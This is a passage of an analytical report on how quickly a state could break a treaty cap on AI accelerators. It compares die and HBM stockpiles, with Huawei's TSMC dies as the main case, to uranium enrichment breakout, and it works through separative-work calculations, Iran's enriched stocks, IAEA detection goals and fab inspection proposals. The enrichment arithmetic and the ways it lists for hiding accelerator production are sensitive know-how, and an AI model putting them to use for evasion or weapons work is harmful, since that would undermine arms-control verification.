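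Huawei has the best-known die bank for accelerators. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of US export controls. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025) reports an earlier estimate of over 2 million by the think tank CSIS. Epoch AI says Huawei bought the wafers through a shell company for roughly $500 million, which is about $170 per die if they yielded 2.9 million dies.

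Huawei's 910C accelerator uses two of these dies, so the bank could have supplied about 1.45 million accelerators. Huawei also needed HBM, and Chinese companies acquired 13 million stacks, most of them shortly before US controls on HBM took full effect at the end of 2024. SemiAnalysis calculates that this was enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, so the two stocks seemed well matched.

However, memory became the limit first. SMIC was also making Ascend dies by then, and those needed HBM too. Some of the memory probably went to other companies, and some ended up in packages that failed. Epoch's estimate allows for both losses:

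| Huawei's stockpiled HBM | Million gigabytes |
|---|---|
| 80% of 13 million stacks, at 16 gigabytes each | 166 |
| Used in working accelerators, late 2024 and 2025 | 97 |
| Lost in failed packages, at a yield of 80% | 24 |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 45 |

At the same packaging yield, the remainder would supply about 280,000 more 910Cs. SemiAnalysis was more pessimistic in September 2025, expecting China's foreign HBM to run out by the end of that year, while the TSMC dies would last until about mid-2026. It thought CXMT, China's largest memory maker, could produce only about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

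Despite these limits, SemiAnalysis thinks Huawei would have shipped far fewer Ascends without its bank of TSMC dies. It estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. A violator could similarly package stored dies while its first new wafers were still in the fab. To cover that gap of about 17 weeks at a rate of 0.7 million accelerators a year, it would need enough dies for about 230,000 accelerators.

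### Stored HBM

A stock of HBM saves no time if HBM plants are open, because new memory would be ready before the dies. If those plants have closed but packaging plants remain open, a violator without stored HBM would wait 12 to 15 months for its first accelerators. Stored HBM would cut the wait to six or seven months, or to two or three if the violator also had a die bank.

Such a stock can grow quickly. Samsung supplied Huawei with 7 million of the 13 million stacks in the month between the announcement of the US controls and their enforcement.

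The memory seems to stay usable in storage for more than a year, since Epoch expects Huawei to use the last of its 2024 stock in 2026. Compatibility may be a bigger problem, because most of the leftover stacks are an older type that fits the 910C but not the 950DT, the higher-bandwidth version of the Ascend 950. A violator would therefore have to keep a matching accelerator design along with its HBM, and accept that both would become outdated.

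HBM can also be stored inside other products. Notebookcheck describes reports that Chinese companies were removing HBM from products whose makers had attached it loosely for that purpose. SemiAnalysis says that two distributors, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, had supplied China with HBM attached to chips that didn't work. Under a cap, a company could store HBM in permitted products in the same way.

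### Accelerator dies in permitted products

Chipmakers often sell the same die in several products, with some of its functions disabled. If a cap permitted weakened products like Nvidia's H20, the time needed to restore them would depend on how the maker had disabled the functions.

Some limits are only in software, and removing them could take days. In 2021, Nvidia accidentally removed a graphics card's limit on cryptocurrency mining by releasing a test driver. Other limits are physical. The maker can permanently switch off some of a die's cores by blowing tiny fuses during testing, but it could leave the fuses intact on its next batch. Its stock of untested dies for the permitted product would then be a die bank for the accelerator, 9 to 12 weeks from use.

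A similar problem arises when two chips differ in their memory. The Ascend 950PR has the same compute die as the 950DT, but Epoch thinks it uses a slower and more plentiful type of memory than HBM. If a treaty defined accelerators by their HBM, Huawei could legally stock dies for the 950PR and later package them as 950DTs. It would need suitable HBM, but no new wafers.

Gaming GPUs are a borderline case because they can already do AI work. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card uses the same die as its RTX Pro 6000 workstation card, though the Pro 6000 has more cores switched on and three times the memory. Epoch compares the Pro 6000 to the 950PR, which has similar speed and memory bandwidth. Both are suited to prefill, the stage in which a language model reads its prompt, and Epoch suspects that US AI labs may already use the Pro 6000 for it. Capping the 950PR but not the Pro 6000 would be hard to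 justify, and a government with many gaming cards would have much of the same hardware as the Pro 6000.

These cards are in one respect the closest chip equivalent of low-enriched uranium (LEU), because they are a legal stock that already provides part of what the violator wants. Unlike LEU, they need no further processing in a factory, so the delay is the time it takes to collect them, install them in servers and connect them.

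### What a treaty would have to control

The table gives the time to the first accelerators from each stock, assuming that HBM and packaging are available.

| What the violator has ready | Time remaining | Possible treaty rule |
|---|---|---|
| Design file only | 28 to 36 weeks | none that is reliable, because files are easy to copy |
| Design and masks | 26 to 29 weeks | destroy the masks, including those stored off-site |
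| Wafers with finished transistors | 18 to 21 weeks | finish them as declared accelerators, or scrap them |
| Finished wafers | 9 to 12 weeks | package them as declared accelerators, or destroy them |
| Tested and cut dies | about 8 weeks | package them as declared accelerators, or destroy them |
| Complete chips limited only by software | days | count them as accelerators |

Dies should be the first priority, because they remove about four months of the delay and take up little space. HBM is next, especially if the treaty closes the plants that make it. Masks matter least, since destroying them adds a few weeks at most.

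Sealing a stock of spare dies is a much weaker measure than destroying it. In an open breakout, the government would break the seals, which would warn other governments but leave the fixed delay just as short. Counting the dies has the same weakness. A treaty that relied on a delay of six months or more would have to eliminate the spare dies.

A complete ban on new accelerators would make it fairly simple to limit stocks of accelerator dies, because nobody would have a legitimate reason to hold them. Under a quota, legal producers would need to hold some. If a quota allowed 500,000 accelerators a year and each spent 9 to 12 weeks in testing and packaging, about 90,000 to 115,000 would be in testing and packaging at any time. The treaty could limit stocks to slightly above that number, but a violator could still seize those dies and finish them within three months.

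Samsung's rush of HBM shipments came after the US government had announced its controls, and a cap that countries negotiated in public for a year would leave much more time for stockpiling. Negotiators could reduce the incentive to stockpile by counting from a date before the talks, so that any dies or HBM a country added during the talks would be deducted from its later quota. They would need production records from before the treaty to do this.

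## Switching centrifuge cascades to higher assay

Even with a design, masks, memory and packaging ready, a fab needs about six months to finish its first accelerators. A centrifuge plant can start producing higher-assay uranium within days, because it uses the same machines and gas. How long it then takes to make enough for a bomb depends heavily on how enriched its starting material is.

### How much work each assay takes

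An enrichment plant splits its feed into enriched product and depleted tails. No uranium disappears on the way, so both the total mass and the mass of uranium-235 have to balance:

$$F = P + W \qquad\qquad F x_F = P x_P + W x_W$$

Here *F*, *P* and *W* are the masses of feed, product and tails, and *x* with the matching subscript is the assay of each, written as a fraction. The separative work *S* is

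$$S = P\,V(x_P) + W\,V(x_W) - F\,V(x_F)$$

where *V* is the value function:

$$V(x) = (2x - 1)\,\ln\frac{x}{1 - x}$$

*V* is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. *S* therefore measures how much purer the product and tails are, taken together, than the feed. *S* is in SWU when the masses are in kilograms.

Glaser (2008), in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*, explains that *V* has this form so that a machine's separative power doesn't depend on the material in it. A centrifuge rated at 5 SWU a year does about that much work whether it is enriching natural uranium or uranium at 60 percent. Analysts can therefore estimate breakout time by dividing the work required by the plant's capacity.

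Iran Watch, a website of the Wisconsin Project, published such an estimate after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025. It considers a secret plant with 3,132 centrifuges making fuel for five weapons, at 20 kilograms of 90 percent uranium each, with tails of 0.3 percent. If the plant starts from natural uranium, at 0.7 percent, the mass balance gives the feed:

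$$F = 100 \times \frac{0.9 - 0.003}{0.007 - 0.003} = 22{,}425 \text{ kg}$$

All but 100 kilograms of this becomes tails. The work is then

$$S = 100 \times 1.758 + 22{,}325 \times 5.771 - 22{,}425 \times 4.885 \approx 19{,}500 \text{ SWU}$$

Iran Watch assumes the plant can do about 39.3 SWU a day, so the job would take 496 days. The table repeats the calculation for uranium Iran had already enriched.

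| Starting material | Feed needed | Work remaining | Time | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 22,425 kg | 19,464 SWU | 496 days | none |
| Enriched up to 5% | 2,136 kg | 5,987 SWU | 153 days | 69% |
| Enriched up to 60% | 167 kg | 561 SWU | 15 days | 97% |

The last two rows use assays of 4.5 and 54 percent because the IAEA reports only that the material is enriched "up to" 5 or 60 percent.

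Enriching uranium from 0.7 to about 5 percent takes more than twice as much work as going from there to 90 percent, because enrichment consists of removing uranium-238, and most of it has to be removed at the beginning. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are uranium-238. If a plant kept all 7 uranium-235 atoms (real plants lose some in the tails), it would have to remove about 844 uranium-238 atoms to reach 4.5 percent, another 143 to reach 54 percent, and only 5 more to reach 90 percent. The later stages also handle much less material, as the feed column shows.

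Enriched feed raises the production rate *R* in the formula for breakout time. The same 3,132 centrifuges make about 0.2 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a day from natural uranium, 0.65 from 5 percent material and nearly 7 from 60 percent material. At the last rate, the 20 kilograms for one weapon take three days, so a set-up time of a week or two would account for most of the breakout time. A centrifuge plant with a stock of 60 percent uranium is therefore somewhat like a fab, because extra machines would hardly shorten the time to the first weapon's worth of material.

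### The two routes that Glaser simulated

Glaser, a researcher at Princeton University, wanted to know which ways of converting a civilian plant were realistic. He simulated a plant of first-generation centrifuges whose owner breaks out openly and as fast as possible.

In the simpler route, batch recycling, operators leave the cascades as they are and run the enriched product through them again until it reaches weapon grade. After each pass, they discard the tails, which are still partly enriched. In the other route, they connect cascades in series and return the tails to an earlier cascade. This wastes very little uranium, but operators have to change some of the piping first.

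The gas settles quickly in either case. In Glaser's model, a single centrifuge adjusts to new conditions in about an hour. A cascade fed with LEU takes one or two days, and the last batch takes about four days to reach weapon grade.

Glaser's results for output depend strongly on the starting material:

| Starting material | Plant capacity | Batch recycling | Connected cascades |
|---|---|---|---|
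| Natural uranium | about 15,000 SWU a year | 38 to 40 kg a year | 91 kg a year |
| LEU at 3.5% | about 5,000 SWU a year | 107 to 113 kg a year | 93 kg a year |

With natural uranium, batch recycling is a poor choice because the plant spends most of its time making LEU and then discards much of it. Connected cascades produce more than twice as much, so Glaser thinks they would be worth a delay of several months for the piping. But he considers a breakout starting from natural uranium less credible, since a country could make its LEU legally first.

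With LEU already in stock, a plant a third of the size produces more weapon-grade uranium by batch recycling than the larger one does by either route from natural uranium. The waste from batch recycling matters less here because the plant did most of the enrichment when it made the LEU. Batch recycling even slightly outproduces connected cascades, and it requires no changes to the pipes. At 110 kilograms a year, the first 25 would take a little under three months.

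Batch recycling wastes more LEU, which matters if LEU is scarce. It uses about 90 kilograms of LEU for each kilogram of weapon-grade uranium, compared with 32 for connected cascades. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's LEU stock to 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, which contains about 200 kilograms of uranium. By Glaser's figures, that stock would yield roughly 2 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium by batch recycling and 6 with connected cascades, far less than a bomb needs. Iran would have had to enrich more natural uranium first, so the limit blocked the fast route without removing any centrifuges. Seven years before the deal, Glaser had concluded that civilian stocks of enriched hexafluoride should be as small as possible.

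He had little data to test his model against, because governments have kept centrifuge research secret since 1960. He also assumed that each machine does about 2.5 SWU a year, whereas Iran Watch puts the real output of Iran's first-generation machine, the IR-1, at about 0.8. At that rate, the plant in the second row of the table would make around 35 kilograms a year instead of 110, and would need more than eight months to make the first 25. The settling times should be more reliable than the output estimates, because even if they were off by a factor of three, they would still be short compared with the months of production.

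### How long Iran's changes took

Iran has raised its assay several times, usually after telling the IAEA, so there is a real record to compare with the simulations.

In February 2010, Iran told the IAEA that it would enrich uranium to almost 20 percent for use in a research reactor in Tehran. Within about two days, it began feeding low-enriched uranium into a cascade at its Natanz pilot plant. The product reached 19.8 percent by February 11, two days after the feeding started, according to measurements Iran later gave the IAEA.

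Iran stopped this work under the interim agreement of 2013, and the 2015 deal then limited its enrichment to 3.67 percent. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025) lists the steps by which Iran left those limits after the United States withdrew from the deal in 2018. Iran enriched to 4.5 percent in July 2019, to 20 percent at Fordow, an underground plant, in January 2021, and to 60 percent that April. The last two changes were quick. Iran notified the IAEA of the move to 20 percent on December 31, 2020, and had started by January 4. It announced the move to 60 percent on April 13, two days after sabotage at Natanz, and the IAEA confirmed on April 17 that production had begun.

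These intervals start at the announcement, and Iran may have prepared earlier without saying so. Iran also used only a few cascades each time, and converting a whole plant would presumably take longer. Even so, the intervals are consistent with Albright and Burkhard's allowance of 0.4 months, or about 12 days, for setting up a breakout in 2020.

In late May 2021, about five weeks after Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent, the IAEA estimated that Iran had made only 2.4 kilograms at that assay. By June 2025, it had more than 400 kilograms. The fixed delay lasted only days, but the stock took four years to build, partly because Iran added more powerful centrifuges gradually and never devoted the whole plant to 60 percent.

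On January 21, 2023, inspectors made an unannounced visit to Fordow and found that Iran had connected two cascades of advanced centrifuges in a substantially different way from the one it had declared in November. The change was therefore probably no more than two months old. The next day, inspectors took swabs from the equipment, and laboratory analysis found particles enriched to almost 84 percent. Iran said that unintended fluctuations in assay had produced them. Lincy and Milhollin note that the IAEA later verified that Iran had not accumulated any uranium enriched above 60 percent.

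Iran's explanation is plausible, because a cascade's assay can briefly overshoot when its operators change the flow, and a few particles don't amount to a stockpile. But the episode shows how close 60 percent is to weapon grade in practice. Inspectors saw the new connections when they visited the plant. Batch recycling, as Glaser describes it, would not have required any new connections.

### Why published estimates differ

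Lincy and Milhollin estimated in June 2025, just before the strikes, that Iran could enrich enough 60 percent uranium for five weapons in about a week. Iran Watch later estimated 15 days for the same quantity and starting material. Both estimates come from the same organization, and most of the difference comes from different assumptions about the plants.

The earlier estimate counts all the production centrifuges at Natanz and Fordow, which could do about 130 SWU a day. The later one counts the 3,132 machines of a hypothetical secret plant, at 39.3 SWU a day. The earlier estimate also lets the tails stay at 1 percent instead of 0.3, which cuts the work from 561 to 480 SWU. Dividing the work by the capacity gives

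$$\frac{480}{130} \approx 3.7 \text{ days} \qquad\qquad \frac{561}{39.3} \approx 14.3 \text{ days}$$

The number of machines accounts for a factor of 3.3, and the tails for only 1.2. "About a week" is also a cautious rounding of 3.7 days. Lincy and Milhollin call their figure a theoretical minimum, because some centrifuges could perform badly or Iran could use only part of its plants.

Estimates of enrichment time also depend on the assumed output of each centrifuge. Iran says that its IR-6 does about 10 SWU a year, but Lincy and Milhollin assume 6.6, which they infer from how Iran used it at Fordow. Starting from natural uranium, 3,000 of these machines would make enough enriched uranium for one weapon in two and a half months at the lower figure, or about seven weeks at Iran's.

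Analysts also disagree about how much uranium a weapon needs. Iran Watch assumes 20 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, Albright and Burkhard assume 25, and the IAEA's significant quantity corresponds to almost 28 kilograms at 90 percent enrichment. Some experts think a less powerful weapon could use much less. In June 2025 Iran held 440.9 kilograms of 60 percent uranium, enough for ten weapons by the IAEA's measure or thirteen on Iran Watch's assumptions. Lincy and Milhollin say that a slightly smaller stock, of 408.6 kilograms, was enough for up to eight. That seems too low, because their own assumption of about 34 kilograms of 60 percent uranium per weapon gives twelve, which is also the figure in Iran Watch's later article for the same stock.

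Starting material makes the biggest difference to breakout time. In February 2020, when Iran had only low-enriched uranium, Albright and Burkhard estimated that it would need 3.5 months to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one weapon, including set-up. Five years later, Lincy and Milhollin estimated a week for five weapons, excluding set-up. Iran had more and better centrifuges by then, but it also had a stock that had already undergone 97 percent of the enrichment work needed to reach weapon grade. A breakout time means little without the quantity, starting material and plant it assumes, and the same will be true of any estimate for accelerators.

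### From weapon-grade uranium to a weapon

These estimates cover only the time needed to produce enough weapon-grade uranium, which is still a gas at that point. Iran would then have to turn the gas into metal, shape it and fit it into a working weapon. Iran Watch reports that, before the 2025 strikes, estimates for this work ranged from a few months to two years. The strikes probably made it slower, because they killed several senior scientists and damaged the facilities at Isfahan that Iran had used or planned to use to make uranium metal.

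However, Iran could make the other parts of the weapon while its centrifuges were running. Iran Watch says Iran could do this work on a laboratory scale, where it would be hard to detect. The weapon might then be ready soon after the uranium, so adding the time needed for enrichment to the time needed for the other parts would overstate the delay. Lincy and Milhollin add that Iran could use its 60 percent uranium directly in a larger and heavier weapon, though they consider this unlikely because further enrichment is quick.

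A government breaking a cap on accelerators could also overlap the steps by building data centers and preparing its training software while the wafers were in the fab. But a large data center would be harder to hide than a laboratory in Iran.

### Iran's plants and stock since the strikes

In early June 2025, Iran was running about 18,000 centrifuges at three plants, two at Natanz and one at Fordow. Israel began bombing on June 13, and the United States joined nine days later. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three plants, according to Murphy's *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Reuters, 2026). *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (Iran International, 2025) reports that the Institute for Science and International Security counted nearly 22,000 centrifuges knocked out, presumably including some that were installed but not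 running. The institute saw "no identifiable route" to weapon-grade uranium at those plants.

The fate of the uranium is much less clear. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report from June, estimates what Iran had in the form of hexafluoride on the day the bombing began:

| Assay | Stock on June 13, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg |
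| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg |

The IAEA says it can no longer give any information on the size, composition or whereabouts of this stock. Iran had stored some of its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, and in February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance. Iran could have been moving the material, repairing the tunnels or doing something else.

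Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025. The two sides agreed on a way to resume inspections that September, but Iran canceled the agreement in November. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again, and a few days later, satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the larger Natanz plant. According to Xinhua's *Iran's nuclear industry never stopped* (2026), a ceasefire followed on April 8, and a memorandum signed in June gave the two governments until August 17 to reach a final agreement, which they failed to do.

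In September, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the move as largely symbolic, since China and Russia can veto sanctions. Two months later, Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss inspections while under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Since the June 2025 strikes, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which runs on Russian fuel.

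Iran may also have uncounted enrichment capacity. On June 12, 2025, it declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing started that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in Isfahan's tunnel complex. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, written about five months after the strikes, says that another tunnel complex, at Pickaxe Mountain, was not yet operating. Iran said in 2020 that it would assemble centrifuges there, and the institute thinks the halls are also large enough for an enrichment plant.

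Such a plant could use centrifuges that survived the strikes or ones that Iran made in secret. Iran Watch estimates that nearly 4,000 advanced centrifuges were installed but idle when the strikes came, and idle machines are more likely than running ones to have survived the shock and loss of power. Inspectors have had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021. If Iran secretly made a tenth more centrifuges than it installed, it would have another 1,300. A plant with about 3,000 centrifuges would need only the floor area of two hockey rinks.

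For these reasons, nobody outside Iran can calculate its breakout time with any confidence. Iran Watch's estimates range from less than a month, if most of the uranium and some centrifuges are recoverable, to several years if they are not. Even the low estimate excludes the time needed to build and ready a secret plant.

The governments also disagree about what Iran should give up. In October, US Vice President JD Vance called for a "meaningful" reduction in enrichment capacity, according to Murphy. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that the security chief has repeated that position. Judging by Iran Watch's figures, the uranium seems to matter more than the centrifuges. Cutting a secret plant from 3,132 centrifuges to 1,044 would lengthen the time for five weapons from 15 days to 45, if Iran kept its 60 percent stock. Removing all uranium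 enriched above 5 percent and leaving all the centrifuges would lengthen it to 153 days, or to 496 if the 5 percent uranium were removed as well.

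## What inspectors could see, and when

The IAEA has lost track of Iran's enriched uranium because its inspectors can no longer visit the sites. Where they do have access, they aim to detect the loss of a set amount of material within a set time. Inspectors verifying a cap on accelerators would need similar goals but would have to look for quite different evidence.

### The IAEA's detection goals

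Inspectors should be able to notice a significant quantity of nuclear material, which is the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb. The deadline for noticing it depends on the conversion time, which is how long the country would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. When the IAEA estimates this time, it assumes the country has already made and tested all the other parts.

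The table's conversion times come from the 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary, and its standard detection goals come from the 2001 edition.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEU that has not been in a reactor | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days as metal, 1 to 3 weeks as a pure compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
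| LEU | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of HEU metal within a month, even though a country could turn the metal into weapon parts in ten days. It may allow longer in a country where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear work. Inspectors plan their samples to give a 90 percent chance of catching a diversion, or 20 percent at the agency's "low" level.

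Inspectors at an enrichment plant mostly do accounting. They measure the uranium that enters, leaves and remains, and compare it with the operator's records. The totals never match exactly, so inspectors check whether the difference is larger than measurement errors could explain. They also compare the plant's layout with its declared design and take swabs, like those that revealed uranium particles enriched to 84 percent at Fordow.

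In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found that early IAEA inspections repeatedly missed secret nuclear facilities. However, Baker found no sign that any country had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared facility under full safeguards.

### How fast inspectors would have to be

A large commercial enrichment plant could work faster than these goals allow for. *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016), written for the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, uses the example of a plant with a capacity of 4 million SWU a year, more than 80 times that of Iran's plants in June 2025. The example plant has eight units, each with ten cascades of 1,000 centrifuges.

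In Goldston and colleagues' scenario, the operator secretly converts one of the plant's eight units. Nine of its cascades enrich 5 percent uranium to about 34 percent, and the tenth takes that to 94 percent. The other seven units keep making 5 percent uranium to feed it. Recycling the tails would require extra stages, so the operator collects them instead, which wastes uranium but saves time. The plant could then make 12 significant quantities a month, or 17 if it had ten days' production of 5 percent uranium in stock. They think the conversion and the first significant quantity might together take only days.

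At 17 significant quantities a month, the plant would finish one about every two days. Inspectors who visited monthly could arrive after it had made enough material for more than a dozen bombs.

Goldston and colleagues therefore propose instruments that work without an inspector present. Some measure the enrichment level of the gas in the pipes serving each unit, and others weigh the cylinders or measure their contents. To convert a unit, the operator would have to stop its normal flow, which these instruments should detect. But the operator could say the unit was down for maintenance, so Goldston and colleagues also propose ways to detect the conversion itself. These include seals on pipe openings, lasers that detect the hydrogen fluoride formed when uranium hexafluoride leaks, and cameras whose software reports changes to the pipes without releasing pictures.

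Each instrument might send two bits of data every six hours, to show whether it is working and whether a person should check the unit. Inspectors can demand access to the cascade halls on two hours' notice. If the IAEA acted at once, an inspector stationed nearby could enter the halls about eight hours after something went wrong.

False alarms could make this monitoring unworkable. The plant's 24 assay monitors alone would send about 35,000 reports a year, so even one false alarm per thousand would mean about 35 needless visits. Goldston and colleagues think visits prompted by alarms have to be extremely rare, and would use several independent signals to justify them.

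A fab is much slower. Inspectors who came once a month would have about six chances to find accelerators between when the first wafer entered the fab and when the first unit was ready. But they would need a way to recognize an accelerator, because the fab would make it with the same machines and materials as a phone processor. Baker notes that there is no obvious AI equivalent of the particles that centrifuges scatter.

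### The evidence at each stage of a switch

The table counts back from the first finished accelerators. It assumes the normal pace, with HBM and packaging plants open.

| Stage | Evidence | Who has it | Weeks before the first accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| New design begins | circuit code, simulations | the designer and its software suppliers | 67 to 75 |
| Mask order | the complete pattern of the chip | the mask shop and the fab | 28 to 36 |
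| First wafers start | lot records | the fab | 26 to 29 |
| First layers printed | size and layout of the dies | the fab | 25 to 28 |
| Finished wafers leave | electrical tests, shipping records | the fab and the test company | 9 to 12 |
| HBM and substrates arrive | orders, customs records | their makers, customs offices and the packager | about 8, but orders may come months earlier |
| Packaging and final test | the accelerator itself | the packager | 8 to 0 |

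If the fab gave the first lots priority, the wafer starts would come about ten weeks closer to the end.

Design leaves the earliest evidence, but that evidence is the hardest to find. Engineers can work on the files in any office, and inspectors would have to know which one. OpenAI's chip team had only about 40 people in early 2025, and as AI does more of the work, fewer people will be in a position to reveal a project. A violator that kept an old design could skip this stage, leaving no new design work for inspectors to find.

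The mask shop receives the complete pattern for a chip, so inspectors there could check every new mask set against a list of permitted chips. If the fab makes its own masks, no outside company would see the order. Masks made before the cap would also avoid this check, unless inspectors had already recorded them.

The fab's own records show which product is in each lot, so an inspector who could read them might find an accelerator lot on its first day. The operator could mislabel the lot as phone chips, but would also have to falsify the scanners' records of which masks they used.

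The wafer is harder to fake. Once the first layers are in place, an inspector can see whether it has around 64 large dies or 640 small ones. Die size alone would not be enough to identify an accelerator, because some permitted chips for servers and network switches are also very large, and a violator might split its accelerator into several smaller dies and join them during packaging. Under a microscope, the accelerator's many identical cores would stand out, as would the circuits along its edges that connect to HBM. Even if the accelerator were split, circuits for multiplying matrices would fill much of each compute die, whereas they take up only a small part of a phone processor.

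HBM orders are probably the clearest evidence outside the fab. Phones and ordinary PCs don't use HBM, and three companies make nearly all of it. The 0.7 million Rubin GPUs considered earlier would need about 200 million gigabytes, and a country that had stopped making accelerators would struggle to explain an order that large. But the packager doesn't need the memory until about eight weeks before the accelerators are finished, and a country with an old stockpile of HBM would not have to order any.

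If the cap had closed the packaging plants, a violator would have to order new machines 11 to 14 months before it produced its first accelerators. Those orders would come well before the mask order, and the equipment makers would know about them.

### What a switch looks like from outside

From outside, a fab that switched from phone chips to accelerators would look almost the same as before. It would process the same number of wafers with the same machines, so its power use, heat, chemical deliveries and traffic would hardly change. Public data on capacity would not help, because the OECD measures a fab's capacity by the number of wafers it can process each month, regardless of chip type, yield or die size. The OECD also warns that the commercial databases it draws on are not fully complete or accurate.

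Satellites and power data are better at showing whether a fab is running than which chips it is making. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists both as ways to confirm that a fab has shut down. A cap that closed some fabs would therefore be easier to check from outside than one that let them all keep making permitted chips.

A shortage of phone chips could reveal the switch, but only late. Phone wafers already in the line would keep coming out for about 17 weeks, and packaging and testing them would take another six. Customers might notice nothing for 23 weeks, only three to six weeks before the first accelerators were ready. A stock of spare phone processors could hide the shortage for longer.

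Customs and financial records might reveal purchases of HBM or packaging machines. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest using both kinds of records to track AI hardware. They point out that a country can avoid customs checks by making the parts itself, and buyers can use shell companies to conceal their identity, as Huawei did when it bought wafers from TSMC.

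People who work on the switch might report it. Engineers at the design company, the fab and the packager would have to know about it, though some might see only a code name. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does with 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. They add that a determined government could stop employees from contacting inspectors, so inspectors should interview them regularly in person. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also expect whistleblower programs and interviews to work for chip production. I expect them to work less well where reporting the switch counts as treason.

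In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues distinguish unilateral verification methods from cooperative ones, in which a country helps prove its own compliance. They think unilateral methods can show a country's broad activities, such as its investment in computing and power. Finding out which chip a fab is making would usually require the country's cooperation.

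### Proposals for inspecting fabs

Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors count a fab's lithography machines and measure its floor area to work out how many chips it could make at most. This would reveal an expansion but not a switch to accelerators, because the fab would keep the same machines. Their proposal to examine a sample of chips, possibly halfway through production, is more useful here. Inspectors would check the sample for any control features the treaty required, and it would also show whether the wafers held phone processors or accelerators. Inspectors could also stay at the fab permanently.

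Scher and Thiergart, both then at MIRI, propose using inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory checks, and having companies document each transfer of components along the supply chain. They see no major technical obstacle to inspecting fabs and think inspections could start within a year. However, they assume political will like that in the United States after the September 11 attacks, and they have little confidence in most of their estimates.

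*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a registry in which chipmakers report their production and sales, with regular and surprise audits. It is not clear whether every fab would have to register or only those that make high-performance AI chips. A registry limited to AI-chip fabs would leave out a phone-chip fab that might switch to making AI accelerators.

The MIRI draft treaty also lets the Executive Council approve challenge inspections of particular sites where someone suspects a violation. If approval requires consensus, as it would for a cap, the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own fabs. Routine access granted in advance by the treaty would avoid this problem.

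Most of the world's advanced fabs are in Taiwan, which is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan still accepts IAEA inspections under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States, and they suggest a similar arrangement for chips. Taiwan might agree to that but refuse to let Chinese inspectors into TSMC's fabs.

### Protecting trade secrets

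TSMC would also have commercial reasons to object. A fab's recipes and yields are among its most valuable secrets, and the designs of its phone chips belong to its customers. Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security, because the openness a country needs to prove its compliance may also expose its secrets.

The IAEA has a partial solution for inspecting commercially sensitive steps at enrichment plants and other nuclear sites. A country can ask it to draw a separate accounting boundary around such a step. Inspectors can then measure what goes in and what comes out without watching the step itself.

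A similar rule could work well in a fab, because the pattern on a wafer shows what the chip is, whatever recipe produced it. Inspectors could examine wafers between steps without seeing the machines' settings. An image that showed the outline of the die and its largest blocks, but not the individual circuits, would usually be enough to tell a phone processor from an accelerator.

Much of this checking could be automated. Fabs already photograph wafers to look for defects, and a sealed computer could compare the images with those of permitted chips. Like Goldston and colleagues' instruments, it would report only whether a person should look. Harack and colleagues propose a related system for AI data centers, where a facility that both sides had verified would run checks without revealing private data.

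An inspector would still have to examine each new chip design once before the fab could add it to the permitted list. For a phone processor, that might mean seeing the layout of an unreleased product. Inspectors could examine the layout on the manufacturer's premises and take no files away, though some companies would probably still dislike this. The burden should be manageable, since a company like Apple or Qualcomm introduces only a few major processors a year.

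### A few lots in a busy fab

A violator might make only a small share of its wafers into accelerators. If a fab starts 1,000 lots (25,000 wafers) a month and 1 percent of them are accelerators, those ten lots would supply about 7,250 to 12,500 H100-sized dies each month. The fab would make 1 percent fewer phone chips, a drop that ordinary changes in yield could easily hide.

Random checks could still find the accelerators. If a share *f* of lots is forbidden, the number of lots that inspectors must check to have a probability *p* of finding at least one is

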